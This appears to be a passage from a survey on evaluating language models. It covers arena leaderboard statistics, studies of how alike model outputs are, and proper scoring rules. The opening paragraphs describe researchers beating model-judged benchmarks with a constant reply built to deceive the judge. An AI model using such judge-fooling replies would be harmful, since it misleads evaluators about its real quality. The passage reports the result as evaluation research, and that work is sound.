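The most extreme collapse is to give the same answer to every prompt. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tried this with a "null model", a few lines of code that return one constant reply unrelated to the question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for long answers, was 86.5%. The best verified model at the time had 57.5%. The null model also matched or beat the best verified scores on Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, two other benchmarks with model judges.

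The result shows a weakness of grading answers separately. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and the judge handled each as a new case, so it could not notice that all 805 replies were identical. An ordinary model that gives every user the same river metaphor also benefits, without any deception, because the judge doesn't see the repetition. The result isn't evidence that judges like typical text, because the researchers designed the reply to deceive the judge. Constant replies that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons, and human graders would have rejected the winning reply at once.

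Many evaluators have since adopted rubrics, which replace a single overall preference with separate yes-or-no questions about an answer. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with rubrics than with pairwise comparisons, although numerical ratings did about as well. Panels of judges from several companies reduce self-preference further, and examples from experts can help a judge agree more closely with specialists. A rubric written for a particular prompt should also make it harder for an irrelevant reply to pass, unless the reply fools the judge again.

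These changes improve the scoring of each answer, but the judge still reads only one answer or one pair at a time. Software could detect a null model without a judge by checking whether its replies to different prompts are identical. Detecting the repeated metaphor is harder because testers would have to sample the same prompt many times and decide which answers count as different.

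## Evidence from public voting leaderboards

Public arenas replace the model judge with volunteers, who also see only one answer from each model. Arenas then combine votes from people with different needs into one rating per model. Researchers have used published votes to study what this combined rating hides.

### From votes to ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe the voting screen on Arena's site. A visitor can choose the left answer, choose the right one, call a tie or mark both as bad. Arena then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, assuming that model i beats model j with probability

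P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400)),

where R is a model's rating. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on the Elo scale. Equal ratings imply an even chance. The 34 points between first and fifteenth place on the November text leaderboard imply that the leader would win about 55% of votes between the two.

The formula uses only differences between ratings, so Arena also has to set a reference point for the scale. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes a version in which Arena fixed the score of an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 and counted a tie as both a win and a loss. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, so the fit gives extra weight to votes on rarely compared pairs. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, this keeps the scores unbiased however the site chooses its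 pairs. Anyone can check the calculation because LMArena has published the code as *Arena-Rank*.

The site originally used Elo updates, which change two models' ratings after each vote:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much ratings change after each vote. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.64, so with K = 10 it gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 6.4 for a loss. Under this method, recent votes count for more, and the same votes in a different order give different ratings. Giving recent votes more weight suits chess players, whose strength changes, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't improve between votes. The switch to Bradley–Terry came in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025).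 The new method gives every vote equal weight, whenever it was cast, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Leaderboard Hacking*.

The formula has no term for the voter. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C in 69% of votes, whoever is voting. When real voters have different preferences, fitting the formula to their votes still produces a ranking. Fleisig and colleagues point out that this ranking is in effect a Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average chance of being preferred to the others.

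### Identical votes from two different populations

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this average can hide by comparing two populations that each rank six models, a to f.

| Population | Rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | 60% of voters: a b c d e f |
| | 40% of voters: f e d c b a |
| Second (10% of voters each) | a b c f d e; c b d f e a; c d a f b e; a e b f d c; b e d f a c |
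| | a d e f c b; a d e f b c; b c e f a d; b c e f d a; a c d f e b |

In both populations, the model whose letter comes earlier in the alphabet wins each pairing by 60% to 40%. For example, a beats f among the 60% in the first population, and among six of the ten groups in the second. The average win shares for a to f are therefore 60%, 56%, 52%, 48%, 44% and 40%, and the Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f in both populations.

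Suppose people try only the top three models. In the second population, everyone's favourite is among them, since half the voters like a best, 30% like b best and 20% like c best. In the first population, 40% of voters rank all three below every other model.

A closer look at the fit wouldn't distinguish the two populations. If every pair meets equally often, the fitted ratings put a about 118 points above f, which implies that a wins 66% of their votes instead of the actual 60%. They also imply that a beats b only 53% of the time. An analyst could see from these errors that the formula is wrong, but the errors are the same for both populations.

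Several votes from the same person would help distinguish the two populations. In the first, everyone who prefers a to f also prefers b to e, but in the second, only a third of the people who prefer a to f do. Arena's fit doesn't use these links because it treats each vote as a separate comparison by a generic voter.

### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues judge a ranking by whether any large group would be better served by a model outside the top places. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model left out, at most 1/k of people prefer it to all k on the list. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models meet this condition for every k. As with the best-of-k scores in the mathematics section, only each person's favorite option on the list counts, so further options of the same kind add nothing.

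In the first population, the test gives these results:

| Length of list | Largest share allowed to prefer one excluded model | Actual share with the order a, b, c, d, e, f | Actual share with the order a, f, b, c, d, e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Top 3 | 33% | 40% | 0% |
| Top 4 | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| Top 5 | 20% | 40% | 0% |

Moving f to second place satisfies everyone, although f loses to every other model in a head-to-head vote. The standard order fails local stability from the top three onwards. Its top two pass even though 40% of people would rather have f, so local stability protects a minority only if the minority is large relative to the length of the list.

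Haghtalab and colleagues build such rankings without knowing everyone's full preferences by asking each sampled user to compare several pairs of models. Their algorithm picks models that represent many users well, sets those users aside, and chooses the next models for the users who remain. They prove that the resulting ranking is approximately stable, but the guarantee is too loose to matter for short lists. It limits the dissatisfied share to about 16/k for a single list of k models. Turning lists into a full ranking multiplies this limit by at least four, to about 64/k, which exceeds 100% for any list shorter than 64 models.

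The evidence for the method on short lists therefore comes from simulations. For the most realistic one, the researchers used LMArena's public dataset of about 140,000 votes and kept the 20 highest-rated models. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then generated artificial voters whose rankings varied around these category rankings. Categories with more votes produced more voters. A parameter φ controlled how much the rankings varied. With φ = 0.1, each additional pair of models ordered differently from the category ranking makes a voter's ranking a tenth as likely, so voters from the same category nearly agree.

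With φ = 0.1, the standard ranking failed at the top four and the top five. In the top-four case, more than a quarter of the simulated voters preferred one excluded model to all four included models. With φ = 0.5, the ranking failed only at the top five, and with φ = 0.9, where voters no longer form large blocs, it never failed. Both new ranking methods passed at every cutoff and setting.

These voters were simulated, and the simulation assumes that tastes cluster by prompt category and that each voter belongs to one category, whereas a real visitor may ask for both code and poems. It shows that the standard ranking can fail when preferences resemble those in Arena's categories, but it can't measure how many real visitors find nothing they like near the top.

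### Where real voters disagree

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) looked for disagreement in about 89,000 real votes from the same Arena dataset, which compared 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted separate rankings by language, language family, task and time. Votes agreed much more within a language than across the whole dataset. Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, came last among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Dividing votes by task alone made little difference, which suggests that the prompt categories in the *Pluralistic Leaderboards* simulation may not capture the largest disagreements.

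They report that opposing votes on the same pair of models cancel most of the decisive votes, nearly two-thirds in one passage and 72% in another. This part of their evidence is weaker than it looks, because most votes would cancel even if all voters had the same tastes. For example, if everyone has a 60% chance of preferring model A on a given prompt, 40 votes in every 100 go to B and cancel 40 of A's, so 80% of the votes cancel.

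The separate rankings also have an advantage unrelated to taste, because Moondra and colleagues tested them on the same votes they had used to fit them. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, and a ranking of 52 models has 51 adjustable gaps, so it can fit 50 votes very closely by chance. Random groups of votes produced much less spread in the ratings than language groups did, which is evidence that chance is not the whole explanation. A stronger test would be to predict votes left out of each fit.

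They also searched for small sets of models that would serve more voters. A set of six covered twice as many votes as the six highest-rated models. As in the Haghtalab example, the best individual models don't necessarily make the best set. However, differences in votes between languages may not reflect differences in taste. A model that writes poor Arabic will lose votes in Arabic even if Arabic speakers want the same kind of answer as everyone else. Someone choosing a chatbot by its overall rating would miss either problem, but only a difference in taste means that voters disagree about what a good answer is.

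### Testing the formula on related models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the one-number assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. They suspected it would fail for near-copies, such as two versions of one model. Voters comparing near-copies can judge only the few details that differ, so a small improvement should win more reliably against a near-copy than against an unrelated model.

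To measure this, they multiplied the rating gap in the formula by a factor k, which was 1 for unrelated models. A k above 1 means votes are more one-sided than the ratings imply. They estimated k at 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, though their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave factors of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, respectively.

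Correlated reactions could produce this pattern. Suppose a voter's reaction to a model is its true strength plus some random noise, and the noise for two models has correlation ρ. Subtracting one reaction from the other removes the noise they share. If unrelated models share none, then approximately

k = 1 / √(1 − ρ),

and a factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Consistent with this, k was larger for pairs of models whose answers had similar wording or formatting. Similarity of meaning predicted it less well.

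The formula is therefore wrong in detail, but the error hardly affects the leaderboard. After the researchers corrected for it, models in the older dataset moved by 2.2 points on average and none moved by more than 8, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The leaderboard is therefore still a good guide to which models win most votes. The small correction doesn't rule out a neglected minority, however, because the two populations in the Haghtalab example produce identical pairwise results, and a test that uses only those results can't distinguish them. Bakshi and colleagues also note that their data can't separate the effect of similar answers from the effect of voters who want different things.

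### When a few people care a great deal

Votes also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the consequences for leaderboards and for training. In its model, each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each option and votes according to a Bradley–Terry formula applied to their own benefits. A number β controls how reliably people vote for the option that benefits them more. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of what the method selects, in the worst case over all populations.

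An example based on their proof, with β = 5, shows how distortion arises. Suppose 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from model a and nothing from any other model. The remaining 80% get nothing from a and a benefit of 0.1 from each of the others. The first group votes for a 99.3% of the time. The second group barely cares, so it still votes for a 37.8% of the time. Overall, a wins

0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 50%

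of its votes against each rival, and the rivals also split their votes evenly with one another. Nothing in the results distinguishes a from the rest, yet its average benefit is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. If there are many models, a method that has to guess will nearly always pick one that is 2.5 times worse.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person gives only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

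D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 for β = 5. For the top model in a Bradley–Terry ranking, the worst case is greater than D and at most D², or 6.4. The same limits apply to a policy, meaning a model's way of choosing answers, if a developer trains it on a reward model fitted to pooled votes and sets no limit on how far it may drift.

With a limit on drift, the guarantee for reward-based training gets much worse, because the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the construction Gölz and colleagues use to show this, nearly all the comparisons involve an option that the trained model can hardly ever use, so the reward model ranks the remaining options badly. Nash learning from human feedback, the game-based method described in the mathematics section, still achieves the best possible guarantee, D. The distortion of a Bradley–Terry ranking also depends on how a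 site pairs models, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues are concerned that Arena shows new and leading models more often. Arena gives rare pairs extra weight, which is meant to correct for this.

These are worst cases, and nobody can calculate the actual distortion from Arena's votes, because the votes don't record how much each voter benefits from an answer. The result also concerns the average person's benefit, which is a separate issue from the neglect of minorities. If everyone in the 60/40 example cares equally about getting the answer they prefer, always answering A gives the highest average benefit and the distortion is 1, but 40% of people still get nothing they want.

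### In defence of arenas

Arenas have advantages over other tests. Visitors ask their own questions, including open-ended ones with no answer key, and new questions arrive every day, so developers can't prepare for a fixed list. The votes also come from people with a use for the answer, which avoids the self-preference researchers have found in model judges.

Comparing two answers also seems to be a fairly stable way to collect opinions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, as people came to expect more. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, whereas a star rating would have made the unchanged models appear to decline.

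Arena has also moved some way beyond a single ranking, so a novelist can consult one that doesn't count programmers' questions. In November 2025 it added rankings for eight occupational fields, including law, medicine and writing, and one for expert-level prompts, which made up 5.5% of all prompts. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, which Haghtalab and colleagues discuss, goes further and estimates a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each prompt.

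The site uses style control to deal with answers that win on presentation. It adds terms to the fit for differences in length and formatting:

log-odds that i beats j = (strength of i − strength of j) + Σ cₛ × (difference in style feature s).

The fit estimates each coefficient c from the votes. If longer answers win more often whichever model wrote them, the length term accounts for that advantage, so it doesn't count towards the models' strengths. In May 2026, Arena added similar terms for two more biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Style control removes the credit a model gets for a familiar layout, but any preference voters may have for familiar ideas still counts towards its strength.

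All these refinements still give each model a single strength within each category or prompt. They help when people disagree because they are asking for different things, but not when two people type the same words and want different answers, as in the 60/40 example. To account for those differences, a site would need to link several votes from each person or ask people what they wanted.

Much of the criticism in this section relies on votes that Arena itself released, which Moondra, Bakshi, Haghtalab and their colleagues analysed. Few companies publish comparable data about their internal tests.

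### Does competition make models more alike?

A ranking by average win share gives developers a reason to imitate the majority's favourite. Suppose a company enters an exact copy of model a in the first population of the Haghtalab example. The copy ties with a and beats the other five models by 60% to 40%, so it shares first place. A copy of f would share last place, even though 40% of people like f best.

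The incentive is different if each person uses only their favourite model. Two copies of a would split 60% of the users, and three copies would get 20% each. A fourth copy would get 15%, less than the 20% that a second copy of f would get. Crowding therefore eventually removes the advantage of copying a in this market. An arena has no such penalty, because each vote compares only two models and a copy never takes a vote that the other copy would have won against a third model.

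The market side of this argument simplifies how real choices work. Bakshi and colleagues had four model judges choose among three answers. When they replaced an unrelated option with a near-copy of one of the other two answers, the odds of a judge choosing the remaining answer over the copied one rose by about 10%. Those odds would have doubled if the copy had been identical and the two had split the original answer's share evenly.

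Private testing strengthens the incentive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that can test many variants has reason to release the one that pleases the most voters, even if another would better serve people whom current models neglect. Arena's April 2026 policy still allows private testing, though it marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version.

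Singh and colleagues also tested whether Arena's data helps a developer. Some of them work for Cohere, which competes on the site. They fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and increased the share that came from Arena from 0% to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Developers can evidently move a model towards what Arena rewards. But a higher win rate doesn't show that the model's answers became less varied or closer to those of other companies' models.

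The voting evidence supports the claim that a single ranking can hide a large minority's preferences, but it doesn't show whether competition on leaderboards has made models more alike. A rise in similarity since 2023 wouldn't be enough to show that leaderboards were the cause, because models might converge for other reasons, such as similar training data or training on one another's outputs.

The most direct evidence would come from testing the private variants. If Arena or a developer made them available, researchers could sample each one many times on the same prompts and check whether companies tended to release the variants whose answers were less varied or closest to those of rivals' models. Comparing released and rejected variants from the same company would hold much of the training data constant. Knowing the reasons for each choice would also help, since a company may prefer a variant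 because it is cheaper or safer.

A controlled experiment could test whether training on Arena votes makes models more alike. Researchers would train copies of several different starting models on Arena preferences, and other copies on the same number of preferences from another source. If the Arena-trained copies ended up more similar to one another than the other copies did, the votes would be a likely cause.

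Each battle in Arena's public datasets contains two models' answers to the same prompt. Where the datasets include the text of the answers, researchers could already track whether answers from different companies have grown more similar, and whether the trend in formatting changed after the site introduced style control in August 2024. They can't tell from these records whether a single model repeats itself, because each battle has only one answer from each model.

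## Studies of what released models write

The river metaphors described earlier come from a much larger test of repetition in *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had typed into a chatbot, picked 100, and sampled 50 answers per request from every model. The 25 models they describe in detail include the strongest or largest from each major developer at the time.

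### Fifty answers to one prompt

Jiang and colleagues measured likeness with an embedding model. This is a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. If we treat two lists u and v as arrows, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²).

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are about 37 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Fifty answers form 1,225 pairs, and the model's likeness score for the prompt is the average similarity of those pairs.

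This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases and 0.9 in 44%, although the temperature was 1.0. Answers to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2.0 with min-p, a sampling method that discards very improbable tokens and is meant to increase variety, but 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page, but both models come from the same company, so this is weaker evidence that developers are converging.

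### One river and a long tail

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenge the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues' description of models' metaphors about time as two clusters, rivers and weavers. They collected new metaphors about time and eleven other topics from 15 more recent models, and also obtained answers from 43 of the original study's models. In the new data, a two-dimensional plot like the one in the original study captures only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings found anywhere from 4 to 52 groups per topic, so the number of clusters reflects the method more than the models.

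Their more direct test did not use embeddings. A language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and recorded what it compared time to.

| Time compared to | 15 newer models (750 answers) | 43 models from the original study (2,150 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| The second most common image | 18.4% (a sculptor) | 4.5% (a thief) |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors. The second cluster was therefore a minor image among many, but the corrected description makes the models look hardly more varied. In the newer set, 132 answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of those came from five models. Of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The effective number of metaphors, this time calculated from entropy, was 1.86, less than the 2 that two equal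 clusters would give.

Using time as the topic exaggerates the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their twelve topics, which included love, silence and food, before collecting any answers. The answers about time were the least varied of the twelve when they compared each model's answers with one another, and the third least varied when they pooled the models.

### How similar are two different ideas?

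The second objection concerns the 0.8 threshold. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so an embedding model will score them as similar even if one is about a river and the other about a thief. When the baseline is answers to unrelated prompts, almost any such pair looks repetitive.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers that give different ideas in response to the same prompt. They separated the ideas by clustering embeddings for 50 prompts and by having a language model label the ideas for 15. The median similarity was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labels. The share of pairs above 0.8 was 32% with clustering and 20% with labels, so a model that never repeated an idea could still have a fifth to a third of its pairs above the threshold. The original figure of 61.2% is still two to three times as high.

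These numbers allow a rough estimate of how often ideas repeat. Let x be the share of pairs that express the same idea. If all of those pairs score above 0.8, and so do 20% of the others, then

x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.612,

which gives x = 0.52. Using 32% instead of 20% gives 0.43. Some same-idea pairs probably score below 0.8, so these values are lower limits. A model that chose evenly between two ideas for each prompt would repeat itself in about half its pairs, so the typical model seems to be at least nearly that repetitive. The estimate is only approximate, because the 61.2% and the correction come from different selections of models and prompts, and because someone has to decide where one idea ends and the next begins.

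The evidence that different models write alike needs a similar correction. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight different models on average. All 50 could come from one model if every model wrote in its own way. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 models if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to the result for distinct models, but nobody knows what number a varied group of writers would produce.

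The basic result also holds for newer models. Across the 15 models, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average similarity between a model's own answers was 0.805. The strongest rewordings of the prompt, one of which told the model to avoid whatever most language models would write, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled.

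Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply, but the current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the version Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes "two visually prominent regions" in the plot, says that unrelated prompts are not a matched baseline, and accepts that sampling methods are an important part of the solution.

### NoveltyBench: credit only for new answers

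Embedding similarity has no natural threshold at which two answers become different. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) instead treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as different.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The researchers took 1,000 from real conversations and added 100 of their own, such as "Tell me a riddle." They also judged 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100 pairs, the classifier agreed with their judgments 79% of the time according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix. A program sorts a model's answers into groups by comparing each new answer with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new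 group if none does.

The number of groups in ten answers is the benchmark's measure of variety. A second measure, utility, also includes quality. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, which the researchers set to 0.8. For k answers,

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i − 1) × uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the quality of answer i, from 1 to 10, if the answer is new, and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. With ten answers, the fraction in front equals 0.224. A model that repeats one perfect answer ten times therefore scores 2.24, while a model that gives ten different answers of quality 5 scores 5. When p is 0, the formula reduces to the quality of a single answer, which is how most benchmarks work. Of 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues found that over 90% judged models on one answer only.

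The 20 models they tested did poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 different answers in ten on average and scored 2.36 on utility, barely more than a perfect answer repeated. GPT-4o gave 2.88 different answers. Two families of open models, whose sizes are public, show how variety changes with size:

| Model | Parameters | Different answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
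| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Larger models are often less varied, but not always. The largest Llama is more varied than the 70-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o gives slightly more distinct answers than its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. Some of the small models' variety is also not useful. The smallest Llama gives the most distinct answers in its family but has the lowest utility, because many of those answers are poor. The Llama models also come from three separate releases, so they may differ in training as well as size.

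### Compared with people

Eight of the NoveltyBench researchers answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and their answers as a group varied more than those of most of the models. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its answers shown in the paper.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues expect this comparison to understate human variety, because all eight people worked or studied at one institution. But the participants also knew they were writing for a test of variety, which may have made their answers more varied. The comparison also sets eight people against one model asked eight times, and one person asked eight times would probably name the same car every time. The group is still the fairer standard for a model that millions of people consult, since its users would otherwise have asked many different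 friends.

The models could match the human group when they saw their earlier answers and had to give a different one, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro then exceeded the group's utility. Paraphrasing the prompt or asking for unusual answers helped only a little. The models could evidently produce alternatives but rarely did so without seeing their earlier answers, so a user who keeps asking for another answer in one conversation gets more varied answers than thirty pupils who each ask once.

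Two other studies also found that models' answers vary less than people's. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and a broad set of models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, even after the researchers controlled for response structure. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers that the law leaves to judgment, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers were more uniform but mostly stayed within the range that people gave.

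*Artificial Hivemind* does not compare models' answers to its open-ended prompts with human answers. Models often compare time to a river, but people might too, since the comparison is at least as old as Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### The same names in thousands of stories

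*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given images or words in order. On average, a model gave its most frequent name to between 21% and 23% of its named characters, whether or not the prompt warned against clichéd names. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages.

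The researchers mainly measured the chance that two characters drawn at random from one model's stories share a name, the reverse of ModeBench's PCMD. It averaged 7.3% under ordinary prompting, about what it would be if each model used 14 names equally often. Leo made up 16.6% of the names in the French stories but only 0.7% of births in the French register, where it is also the most common name. Published fiction would be a better comparison, since novelists don't name characters by sampling a register. Letting models reason before writing did not make names more varied in the four model families where the researchers could test it.

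Forbidding each model's 20 favourite names nearly eliminated those names, but new favourites partly took their place, such as Hemlock in stories by Gemma. The share of English names that appear in a US register also fell from 52% to 20%. A more successful method had the model propose several sets of names and rejected any set containing a name the model had already used too often. This reduced the chance of a shared name by 95%.

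Readers who saw one pair of stories at a time hardly noticed the improvement. Three people, one of them the first author, compared stories using names from this method with ordinary ones, without knowing which was which. They found the new names more natural in six of the eight pairs that had a winner, but judged the ordinary story more creative in seven of ten. The sample is tiny and neither result is statistically significant, but the results fit the earlier point that pairwise comparisons miss repetition.

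### Are models growing more alike?

The arena data did not settle whether models have converged since 2023. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models into nine periods by release date and compared models from different companies within each period. They used the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* and a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of ten everyday objects.

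On the creativity test, the average similarity between companies' models rose from about 0.50 in the first period to more than 0.60 in the last. On the open-ended prompts, it rose only from about 0.66 to just under 0.68. These values can't be compared with the 0.8 threshold because Patel and colleagues used a different embedding model from the earlier studies. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times to check that no single company caused the trend, each time choosing the models that represented each company at random, and similarity rose every time.

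That check covers the choice of models but not the choice of prompts, and the larger trend is based on only ten objects. The researchers embedded each list of uses as a single text, so the measured similarity could rise without the ideas converging if newer models format their lists more alike or write lists of more similar length. Each model answered each prompt once, so the study doesn't show whether individual models became more repetitive.

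### Do higher-scoring models repeat themselves more?

The Divergent Association Task, a creativity test for people, asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible and scores the list by the average distance between the words' embeddings. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave the test to 55 models, 40 times at each temperature. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, and "quasar" appeared in 39 of 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40, even at a temperature of 2.0. The score rewards differences within one list, so a model can do very well while giving nearly the same list each time. A short program that picks distant words scored 94.1, compared with an average of 78.4 for people.

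Schapiro and colleagues also compared measures of variety with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam that they use as a proxy for general ability. Models that scored higher tended to give less varied answers to the *Artificial Hivemind* prompts (a correlation of −0.59). The correlation with NoveltyBench utility was weaker, at −0.32, and could be due to chance because the comparison covered only about two dozen models. Utility also includes quality, which may offset some of the loss of variety in stronger models.

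Arena's creative-writing rating correlated with the same exam at 0.87. If all these correlations came from one set of models, they would limit how the rating and variety could be related. For three quantities, the correlation between the first two must lie within

r₁₃r₂₃ ± √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)),

where r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with the third. With 0.87 and −0.59, the range is −0.91 to −0.12, so higher-rated models would have to be less varied overall. With NoveltyBench's −0.32, it is −0.75 to 0.19, which leaves the direction open. The actual sets of models overlap only in part, so even the first result is suggestive rather than proven.

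Neither range shows whether the rating predicts variety among models of equal ability, because the lower end of each corresponds to a perfect negative relationship once exam results are held fixed, and the upper end to a perfect positive one. Exam results are also an imperfect substitute for size and training method, which companies often keep secret. A highly rated model may be repetitive because it is large, because of how its developer trained it, or because the developer selected it for its rating, and comparisons between finished models can't separate these explanations.

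Some sameness has a source other than scores. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced recurring stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. Developers may have chosen those stories because they scored well, but a model would learn the pattern from them regardless of why they were chosen. Patel and colleagues also can't rule out sources other than scores for the convergence between companies.

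Of these studies, the one by Schapiro and colleagues comes closest to a controlled comparison. It compared five base models with their own instruction-tuned versions, so size and original training data were the same within each pair. On the noun test, instruction tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 and reduced the number of different words in 40 lists from 296 to 97. The base models received the test as a text to continue rather than as an instruction, which may explain part of the difference. Instruction tuning also changes several things at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss of variety came from pursuing a higher score.

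## Trials of probability scoring and calibration

A model can attach a probability to its answer, as in "Canberra, 95% sure", and a test can grade both the answer and the probability. Meteorologists have graded rain forecasts this way since the mid-20th century. Such grades are an obvious candidate to replace accuracy because the best of them don't reward forecasters for exaggerating.

### Why it pays to state the true probability

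Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. On the evidence available, A is right with probability p. The model states a probability q for A. Let a be 1 if A turns out to be right and 0 if it doesn't. Two common penalties, where lower is better, are

Brier score: (q − a)²

Logarithmic score: −log q if A is right, and −log(1 − q) if B is right.

The standard reference for the theory is Gneiting and Raftery (2007), *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if no other answer scores as well. Researchers had been using such rules in meteorology, economics and psychology since the 1970s, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

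For the Brier score the proof takes one line. A is right with probability p, so the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. Overstating or understating the probability by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the average penalty. For the logarithmic score, the slope of the average penalty with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so again the only minimum is at p.

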